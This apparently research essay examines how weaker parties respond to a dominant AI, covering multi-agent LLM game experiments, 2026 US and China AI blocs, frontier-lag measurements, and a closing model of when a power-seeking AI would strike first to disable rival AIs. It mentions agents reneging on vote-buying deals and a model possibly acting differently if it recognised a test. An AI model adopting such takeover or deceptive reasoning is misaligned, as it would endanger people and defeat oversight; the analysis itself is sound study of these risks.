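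This looks like a coalition failing to coordinate, though the voters may have had little to complain about. In the mixed groups, agents contributed in at least 99 per cent of turns under elected managers. A better test would be whether the voters coordinate against a manager who steals from them.

Agents also traded votes for rewards, and five of the six models did so once the manager's job came with a salary. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish, both sides honoured only 18 per cent. Voters broke 39 per cent and managers 33 per cent. Weaker agents that sold their support and managers who bought it therefore both took a considerable risk.

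### Voting out the strongest player

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which the weaker players always have enough votes to remove the strongest. Seven AI players talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy analysed 999 games among 49 models.

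GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent, whereas seven equally good players would win 14 per cent each. The others evidently did not unite against it reliably, although each player had only one vote. In the human three-player experiments, everyone could see the weights, but Murphy hid the models' names, so the other players had to work out from GPT-5.5's behaviour that it was the strongest. A player that is good at persuasion may also be good at seeming harmless, and a dominant AI could have the same advantage over a coalition.

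Murphy also found that when the two finalists came from different developers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist from their own developer. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and too small to detect for Anthropic's. Since the names were hidden, the voters presumably responded to something familiar in the finalists' style or arguments. If this carries over to higher stakes, the first models to support a leading AI might be weaker ones from the same company.

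The published game logs include private conversations and the players' reasons for each vote, so researchers could count how often players tried to eliminate someone for looking strong and how often they sought that player's protection instead.

### Trust among equals

Even willing partners need some trust in each other, and language models do not always have it. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play 320 games based on the security dilemma. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends after any attack. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while another attacks.

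| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

The games do not test balancing, because no agent was stronger than another and two could not single out the third. But they suggest that adding members could make a coalition more fragile. Nearly all the wars in the basic and message versions began in the first period, before any agent could have read a message, so the prospect of talking seems to have reduced the violence more than anything the agents said.

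A coalition also needs members whose preferences stay consistent. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents built on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 sort themselves into teams for answering questions. With a plain prompt, 42 per cent of attempts ended in an arrangement that no agent would choose to leave. A prompt that guided the agents through each team's skills and costs raised this to 73 per cent, mainly by making their preferences more consistent. These teams had no leader to resist, and the models are from 2024.

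Agents free-rode less than one might expect in some of the games with a common fund. Without a manager, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent contributed in 99.5 per cent of turns over 20 rounds, although Qwen contributed nothing when it played with copies of itself without communicating. In mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok, however, those two models' contributions drifted towards zero. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so their percentages may overstate how much agents cooperated when they gave very little.

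### The missing experiment

None of these studies increases a leader's strength in steps and records where resistance stops. Borah's move from boss to king comes closest. It increases what the leader can take, but the others never have a chance to win.

A first version of the experiment could reuse the earlier example of four weaker parties, with the same strengths, odds and payoffs. Agents would score 10 points for a victory, 0 for a defeat and 3 for standing aside. The experimenters would set the leader's strength anywhere from 1 to 8, each agent would choose privately whether to fight, and a computer would draw the winner. The leader's strength at which agents stop fighting would suggest how they reason.

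| What the agents expect | Leader's strength at which resistance should stop |
|---|---|
| Each thinks it would fight alone | 1.5 |
| Each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the leader | 3.8 |
| Each is sure that the others will fight | 6.1 |

If bystanders also received 10 points after a victory, the full coalition should hold only up to a leader's strength of about 2.7. To test whether a growing threat first provokes resistance, the experimenters could extend the range of strengths and give bystanders 12 points divided by the leader's strength. Fighting should then be worthwhile only at strengths between about 1.3 and 12. Another version could let agents lend their strength to the leader for an extra point, which would distinguish bandwagoning from staying out.

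With only five games at each strength, an observed resistance rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. A hundred games at each strength would reduce this to about 10 points. Testing eight strengths would then take 800 games per model, fewer than Murphy analysed in total. The instructions should use neutral labels rather than words such as "balance" and "resist". Some games should pair a single agent with three scripted partners who always fight, and the agent should be told that they will. An agent that still gives in to a leader of strength 5 has misjudged the odds or dislikes risk, since it has no reason to distrust its partners.

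A harder version would replace the stated strengths with real ones. The leader could be a more capable model, or one with two, four or eight times as much computing time. The contest could be an exercise in attacking and defending computers on a sealed network. The experimenters would measure each side's strength in trial matches, but the weaker agents would have to judge it for themselves. Each agent could also have a long task to finish, using computing time that the winner may confiscate, so that it had more than points to lose. It might still behave differently if it recognised that the contest was a test.

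## What are governments doing as the United States and China pull ahead?

In 2026 the United States leads in AI because its companies have the best systems, and China is second. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that China was closing the gap in chips and advanced AI but still trailed. Other governments are deciding how much to rely on each country and whether to build their own systems. Their choices show how weaker parties behave when someone else has the best AI, but can't show how governments would treat an AI acting for itself, because no such AI is involved.

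### Two blocs

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its members agree to cooperate on the things AI needs, such as chips, minerals, energy and data centres. China followed in July 2026 with the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which it presents as open to every country.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that sets up an organisation in Shanghai |
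| Size | 7 signatories at launch, 25 by August 2026 | 29 signatories in July 2026, later 38 |
| Some members | Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, India, Israel, the UAE, the EU | Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia, Cuba, Iran, Vietnam |
| What members hope to get | Investment, a place in AI supply chains, access to American technology | A say in technical standards, open-source AI, help in building up their own industry |

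The Pax Silica counts come from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the think tank ITIF. It also counts 35 countries that signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on spreading the use of AI.

The Pax Silica Declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, sets out shared aims but guarantees its signatories nothing. The signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and they list frontier models among the areas for partnership. They also want to coordinate enforcement of their rules on sensitive technology and keep networks and data centres out of the control of "countries of concern". The declaration doesn't name these countries or mention China anywhere.

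The United States has since added some practical schemes. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes one that would speed partners' AI goods through Panama. On 15 November, ten participants, including the United States, signed another declaration in San Francisco. The declaration provides for working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), with five proposed so far on topics including supply chains, security and the use of AI in key industries.

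WAICO's founders come mostly from the developing world. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, and The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU joined. WAICO's aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC, a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as common technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source AI. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной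 организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) puts the later total at 38 and reports that Russia's acceptance of the treaty took effect on 26 November.

China provides much of its offer outside the organisation, through cheap models that anyone can download and through development money. It has given grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to a count by the research lab AidData cited in Business Standard.

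The US-led bloc has the looser legal form, yet it is stricter about its members' ties to other countries. China has invited the EU to join WAICO, according to a Brussels report relayed in Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington urged the United States to join in November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains the difference in Business Standard by noting that the United States already has a strong network of allies, whereas China has to court other countries to build a coalition.

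### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later, it became a founding member of WAICO at a ceremony in Shanghai. The same Kazakh minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, attended both events.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica mostly for economic reasons. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), Madiyev says the country wants to process its critical minerals at home rather than export them raw, and to attract data centres, high-tech factories and foreign technology. Earlier that year the government signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". WAICO offers Kazakhstan a say in setting standards and good relations with China, a neighbour it can't risk offending. Chinese companies invested a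 record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials. A country report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) lists China, Russia and Italy as the country's main trading partners.

In August, Reuters obtained an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* reported that the draft warned that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both blocs. Reuters couldn't establish when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first.

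If the leak was meant to sway Central Asian governments, it did not work. IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) describes Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan as pushing back. Uzbekistan has signed up to WAICO and also wants closer cooperation with the United States on AI.

By October the State Department had publicly told reporters that a country "substantively engaging" in projects built around a rival vision of AI could not also count as a trusted partner in Pax Silica. This is a little softer than the draft, which objected to membership itself. A government could sign China's treaty, send a junior official to the meetings and argue that it was not substantively engaged, though Washington might not accept that argument.

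Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco in November, but neither were the EU, Norway or Sweden, so its absence is weak evidence of punishment. Stronger evidence would be the withdrawal of something Kazakhstan already has, such as American support for the data centre project.

### Is there still room to hedge?

Experts quoted in Business Standard think countries may be losing the freedom to choose between the two powers, and the State Department's statement supports this view. The Indian Express reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models.

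Countries can hedge without joining anything. Indonesia belongs to WAICO, but a senior economic official there says it wants to work with both powers and choose the best system. Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica and says it is considering WAICO. In Saudi Arabia, the start-up Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, while the kingdom buys advanced Nvidia chips. Even Japan, one of the closest American allies, is likely to use cheap Chinese models for lower-risk work, according to Takahiro Tsuchiya, a Japanese professor. Model downloads are much harder for American officials to count than treaty signatures.

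*ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) argues that South-East Asian countries can still hedge but need to organise themselves better first. Joint action would help because Washington can exclude one small country more easily than ten.

The value of hedging also depends on how close the second power is to the first. Suppose a country values American AI at 10, Chinese AI at 6, and access to both at 12. If it takes both, the United States may find out and exclude it, leaving it with only Chinese AI. If the probability of exclusion is q, hedging has an expected value of 12 − 6q, which is more than the 10 from staying loyal to the United States when q is below one third.

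| Value of Chinese AI | Hedging pays if the chance of exclusion is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 9 | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why American threats could become more frequent and less effective at the same time. As Chinese models improve, a country loses less by defying an American threat. If the United States pulled away from China instead, even a modest risk of exclusion would make most countries choose a side. So the room for hedging depends mainly on the gap between the two leaders, and much less on how far Kazakhstan trails either of them.

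This example also assumes that a loyal partner can count on getting American AI, which partners had reason to doubt after June.

### The Fable 5 cut-off

Anthropic, an American AI company, had two new models in June 2026. Mythos 5 was the more powerful, and Fable 5 was a more limited version for the public. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had just extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of both models.

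The Department of Commerce used export controls to do this. Its order covered "any foreign national", including those living in the United States. Anthropic said the department had mentioned a risk that somebody could compromise the models and that the models might fall into the wrong hands. The government also stopped OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

The government had lifted its restrictions on both companies by late October, so the cut-off lasted less than five months and perhaps much less. Allies got their access back, but the United States had shown that it could withdraw that access overnight.

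Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and middle powers, doubts that Washington considered its allies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that officials wanted to shut down Fable for domestic cybersecurity reasons and that export controls were the quickest tool available. He calls the effect on the rest of the world "collateral damage". Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic. Speaking about US policy in general, he said that the United States manages the release of its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners don't come under attack.

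If Leicht is right, the leader broke off supply while it still needed its followers for chips and minerals, apparently without noticing that it had made a promise. Six months before the cut-off, Japan, Britain and others had signed a declaration about partnership on frontier models. This differs from the worry discussed earlier, that a leader would cheat its followers once it no longer needed them.

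On 1 June, Gupta (2026) had warned of such dependence in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*. She gives the example of Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's satellite service in the area. She worries even more about a "soft kill switch", by which a supplier's home government could have a model slowed down or made slightly less accurate, and the customer might never be able to prove it. She considers Chinese suppliers no safer, since Chinese law obliges them to help the state security services.

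The allies' responses were mild. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the EU stressed digital sovereignty, meaning control over its own technology. Omran Sharaf, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, said his country wanted "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners, and that it was too early to tell what the cut-off would mean. Saif Khan, a former American official, expected much of the world to shift at the margin towards Chinese models that users can run themselves. Helberg dismissed the push for digital sovereignty as "synchronized mediocrity".

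The same month, the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty and mentions a new plan to strengthen its chip supply. Within weeks of the cut-off, the EU had moved closer to the United States while trying to depend on it less. Neither step was necessarily a response to the cut-off, since the EU had attended the first Pax Silica summit as a guest in December and plans for chip factories take more than a few weeks to write.

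On this evidence, the cut-off pushed allies towards hedging more than towards open resistance. Suppose, in the example above, that doubts about supply lower the value of American AI alone from 10 to 8, but lower the value of having both only from 12 to 11, because Chinese AI now also serves as a backup. Hedging is then worthwhile as long as the chance of exclusion is below 60 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. Open resistance would have meant withholding chips or chipmaking equipment from American companies, as Forethought's plan for middle powers contemplates, and none of the reported responses included anything like that.

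### What the advisers recommend

Much of the advice to middle powers starts from a speech that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney gave at Davos in January 2026. He urged countries like Canada to work together so that stronger states could not coerce them one by one.

*Capability club*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and that in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models while all other countries released 13. A middle power could ask either country for special access, but that would leave it open to coercion, and building a frontier model alone would cost too much. The article therefore proposes a club of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would do research together, share data centres and offer poorer countries an alternative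 to American and Chinese AI.

The club would bet on new approaches to AI, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world, because members can't match the two leaders' spending on the current approach. This is a weak point in the plan because, by the article's own account, even a successful new approach would need a great deal of computing power. The main European contribution is a €20 billion programme of supercomputers with up to 100,000 advanced chips per site.

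Leicht thinks that anyone serious about independence would have to spend far more. In an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he estimates that a frontier programme for a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The case for spending that much assumes that the best AI will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that nobody can rely on the United States to share it. A country that accepts both assumptions has little choice but to own a frontier system.

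Leicht has long been a sceptic. He writes that models slightly behind the best may be good enough, or that the United States may prove more reliable than it looked in June. The current way of building AI could also reach a dead end, he adds, which would let others catch up by a different route. He still thinks access deals and shared dependence are the best option. He says readers can take his programme either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless.

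His main practical worry is that members would leave the project. The United States could offer Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls to do so, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to be reliable members because they need American security guarantees, which leaves the EU, Canada and Australia. The interview describes the cost as bearable for the G7 without the United States, but that group includes Britain and Japan, so the countries he expects to join would each have to pay more. Members would need to hand over most of their money, staff and computing power in advance, in a form they couldn't easily take back. Doing so would serve the same purpose as the binding promises that weaker parties in the models lacked, and governments would find it just as hard to adopt.

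Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that although no middle power can match the United States or China alone, together they can preserve a meaningful choice between the two. Hedging jointly would cost much less than building a frontier model, but it works only while both countries are worth choosing. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, including aligning with one of the superpowers and specialising in one part of the supply chain.

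Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October, argue that the right choice depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Nobody can yet know either. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

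The Chokepoint World scenario combines fast progress with a large premium. A few companies stay ahead because they have far more computing power and can stop others from training cheaper models on their models' answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has good reason to restrict access to the best systems, as it did in June. A middle power needs to supply something the United States can't easily replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such leverage is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the most dangerous ones. They warn that a country that waits for certainty may act too late. They give the example of Taiwan, which they say would be worse off today if it had not invested in chips in the early 1980s.

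The frontier premium (how much more the best model can do than a free one) is a better measure of what a middle power has at stake than its own distance from the frontier. A country with no AI industry can tolerate dependence if a free model does nearly everything the best one does. If the premium is large, losing access would do serious harm, so the threat of a cut-off gives the country a strong reason to obey. But a large premium also makes an independent frontier model more valuable, which gives the country more reason to resist.

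In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 24 November 2026), Gideon Rachman doubts the project as a whole, arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. This is a fair objection to plans that assume middle powers are still free to refuse. It is weaker against advice to build leverage in supply chains, since countries such as Japan and South Korea already have some.

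### Balancing, bandwagoning or hedging?

The moves of 2026 don't fall neatly into one category, partly because there are two strong states to respond to.

| Move | Most natural reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain sign Pax Silica | Bandwagoning with the United States, balancing against China | Security ties that are older than modern AI |
| Russia and Iran join WAICO | Balancing against the United States, bandwagoning with China | Hostility to Washington over matters other than AI |
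| Kazakhstan joins both blocs | Hedging | Trade and investment from both sides |
| Indonesia joins WAICO and wants American technology too | Hedging | A search for the best price |
| The EU signs Pax Silica and supports its own chip industry | Hedging, with some balancing | Ordinary industrial policy |
| France backs its own AI company, Mistral | Balancing by building up its own strength | Commercial ambition |

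The governments in the first row resemble the European states that sided with Britain, the strongest naval power, to resist the strongest army on land. Some members of Pax Silica fear China more than they trust the United States, so counting every signature as support for the leader would exaggerate how much of it is bandwagoning. China has already used its near-monopoly in critical minerals against Washington in their tariff dispute, which gives any importer of those minerals a reason to look for other suppliers, whoever has the best AI.

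Trade is consistent with Kazakhstan's membership of WAICO, but it can't explain why Japan, South Korea and Australia joined an American bloc so early, since China is the largest trading partner of all three. Their military alliances with the United States explain it better. Fear of China doesn't explain every choice either, because Vietnam joined WAICO despite a long dispute with China over the South China Sea.

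Some governments may not have thought they were choosing a side in AI. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Indian media presented Pax Silica mainly as an agreement about semiconductors, while the State Department insisted it was always more about AI. A government that joins in the hope of getting a chip factory has not decided how to respond to a dominant AI. The declaration is also not binding, so it would be much more informative to see what countries do when membership means losing something, such as a Chinese contract.

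No group of middle powers has combined against both leaders. The capability club and Leicht's programme are still proposals, and their likely members have spent the year joining one bloc or dealing with both. The earlier model predicts this when parties doubt each other and face a strong leader with something to offer. One would expect the same if most governments don't regard American AI as a serious enough threat to justify joining a coalition against it.

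It is especially hard to separate the effect of the size of the American lead from the other reasons countries align with Washington. Pax Silica grew from 7 signatories to 25 while, by most accounts, China was catching up, which doesn't fit the idea that a growing American lead drew countries in.

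## How large is the lead today, and how large would be too large?

Whether China was catching up while Pax Silica grew depends on the test. Business Today (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

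If a test is too easy, a model that is far behind the leader can score almost as well. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro each solve 96 per cent of one set of competition maths problems. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scores 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 per cent. The lag in time between models is therefore a more useful measure than the percentage difference in their scores, though it also has problems.

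### Four months or nine?

The lag of open-weight models matters most to the weakest parties, such as small developers and governments without their own frontier AI, because they can always fall back on a model that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points.

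Skill at attacking computer networks is closer to what a struggle between AIs might require. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

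A model's lag can vary by task. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar to an American model from December overall, but to one from February on cyber tasks.

The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. On DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI put it eight months behind, using tests it had fixed in advance. Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model from July, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks its developer reported, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, a joint British and American test found it well below the best American models at cyberattacks.

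Newer figures are at the higher end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thinks Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying American models' answers.

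Even with perfect tests, a lag would be hard to state precisely, because new models come out only at intervals. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2026. It ranked above GPT-5, which was over eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old, so its lag was somewhere in between. Its score was also uncertain, ranging from about 148 to 159. The top of that range matches the score of the best model OpenAI released the same week.

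Converting points into months doesn't settle how large the lead is, because the estimates differ. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would take almost seven months to close, but Epoch's own estimate of the lag is four months.

### Who has been on top

The gap between the leading companies is much smaller. The top place on Epoch's index has moved between them, as the scores and release dates in its tables show.

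| Company on top | From | Models | Held for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, later GPT-5 | 7 months |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2, later GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 weeks |
| Google | 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 days |
| OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, later GPT-5.5 Pro | Until late May at least |

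OpenAI had also led before Google first did, so the lead changed hands six times in less than a year. Some of these changes may not be real, since GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Anthropic came close to taking the lead on 5 February 2026, when it released a model that scored 0.6 points below the one OpenAI released that day.

By late May, Google's best model was nearly 3 points behind OpenAI's, a gap of a little over two months at the frontier's usual pace. If we treat the leader as a single company, it has had at least one rival close behind throughout this period. A coalition that included the second and third companies would be in a much better position than one made up of parties that run open models.

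### What the scores leave out

Epoch and the government institutes mostly test models that developers have released or are about to release. Epoch's table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. A company can use a model internally for months before release. If the leader held each new model back for three months and its followers released theirs at once, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of seven.

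Benchmarks also test one system at a time, whereas a struggle would depend partly on how many copies each side could run. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind but estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If each side's best model needed the same hardware per copy, the United States could run about 16 copies for every Chinese one, an advantage that the six-and-a-half-month lag doesn't measure.

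Cheaper models can offset some of this. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, a weaker party could make about 70 with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek did worse on this exercise than a mid-range Anthropic model that was seven months older, and more attempts don't help if they all get stuck at the same step.

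### How a constant lag hides a growing gap

Suppose a follower is always four months behind. How much more the leader can do at any moment depends on how fast both are improving. One common measure of capability is the length of task that an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles at regular intervals, then

leader's task length / follower's task length = 2^(lag / doubling time)

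| Doubling time | Ratio with a 4-month lag | Ratio with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 16 |

If progress speeds up, the capability gap grows even though the follower is never more than four months behind. The gap can also grow while the lag shrinks. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag on cyber tasks fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four over the same period, the ratio of the leader's capability to the followers' would have risen from 2.2 to 2.6.

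METR, a research organisation that measures these task lengths, found that they doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would make the ratio about 2.6 with a four-month lag. METR has since lowered some of the recent measurements by up to 20 per cent, and it considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few long tasks. Other estimates of the doubling time from 2026 are closer to four months. The bottom row of the table is a warning about faster progress, since nobody has shown a doubling time of two months.

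Epoch AI's index shows a similar pattern. Models that don't reason step by step before answering improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one.

A steady ratio may not be safe either. If the length of tasks AIs can do doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind, a follower that can do 8-hour tasks faces a leader that can do 16-hour ones. A year later, they can do 64-hour and 128-hour tasks. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64. The follower's chances would be unchanged under Hirshleifer's ratio formula but far worse under his difference formula. This comparison uses task length as a measure of strength, which is only a guess.

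### When the leader can strike first

American officials and companies usually ask how large a lead is enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked this question of people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead of China before it slowed down. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and Qian concludes that in practice it is "the larger, the better". Qian also argues that fear of losing a race shapes this view more than benchmarks do.

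For weaker parties, the question is how large a lead would be too large. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer the most explicit answer, in a model of two very capable AIs that seek power. The first to appear wants to disable the second before it can interfere. The second wants to put up a defence in time. Three durations decide the outcome:

- attack time, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack
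- defence time, which the follower needs to protect itself
- lag, by which the follower's development starts later than the leader's

Each AI also needs some time to develop before it can do either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that this takes equally long for both, so it cancels out. The leader prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time

An attack succeeds if it takes less time than the lag and the defence combined, because the follower can't start defending itself until the lag has passed. The lag is therefore too large once it exceeds attack time minus defence time. An attack that takes less time than the defence succeeds even with no lag. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the follower can be at most 27 days behind and still defend itself.

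Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model them as random variables with bell-shaped distributions. They give two numerical examples, which are easiest to follow when expressed in days.

| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Probability that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | About 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.003 |

The results are this extreme because each duration has a standard deviation of only one to three days. If the lag and attack time in the second example each had a standard deviation of ten days, the leader would win about 20 per cent of the time. Current estimates of lag differ by months, so a realistic calculation would rarely give a probability near 0 or 100 per cent unless the average lag and attack time were very far apart.

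Epoch's four-month lag can't be put directly into this condition, because it measures the time between products with similar test scores, while the model's lag is the time between the arrival of two AIs that both seek power. Companies that are four months apart on a benchmark today could be a week or a year apart in building power-seeking AIs. If that gap were also four months, the leader would prevail if it could prepare an attack in less than four months plus the defence time.

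Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker than defences, at least in cyber conflict and when neither side has invested much. If a system has 100 security holes and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that they find the same one is 1 per cent. A defender that finds and repairs 95 of the holes would stop an attack through a randomly found hole 95 per cent of the time, so heavy investment can give the defender the advantage.

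An experiment with Firefox shows how short an attack time can be. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. GLM-5.3 is an open model months behind the frontier, so followers can also attack faster than others can defend.

### Unsure who leads

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks. A more realistic leader would weigh its chance of victory against what it would lose by failing. Suppose victory is worth 10 to it, peace is worth 6 and a failed attack is worth 0. It should then attack if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If retaliation or lost trade made failure worth −10, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent.

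Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attack. In the first numerical example, the leader is almost certain to prevail. But if an AI thinks it is equally likely to be 60 days ahead or 60 days behind, its chance of success is only about 50 per cent, because its attack will come too late if it is behind. That chance is too low for either version of the leader above to attack. The possibility that somebody else is preparing to attack also makes defence more attractive.

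Public rankings reduce this doubt by showing each developer roughly where it stands. Unreleased models restore some of it. Political scientists often argue instead that better information about relative strength prevents war, but they mean rivals who can use the information to strike a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the commitment problem would keep the AIs from reaching one.

More AIs also make total victory harder, since the leader has to defeat each one and may have to divide its resources between the attacks. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each follower and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 73 per cent with three followers and 53 per cent with six. But followers that run the same software may share security holes, so that one successful method would work against all of them.

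### Followers that share a defence

The most important omission for a checking coalition is any way for followers to combine their strength. Each one survives or falls alone, so six AIs with good defences and six that have just begun to build them don't help one another. Even very simple cooperation would change the result. Suppose three followers are 60, 120 and 240 days behind, a defence takes 10 days and the leader's attack takes 100. The nearest follower has its defence ready on day 70 and survives, while the other two fall. If it gives them a copy on day 70 and the copy works on their systems, all three survive.

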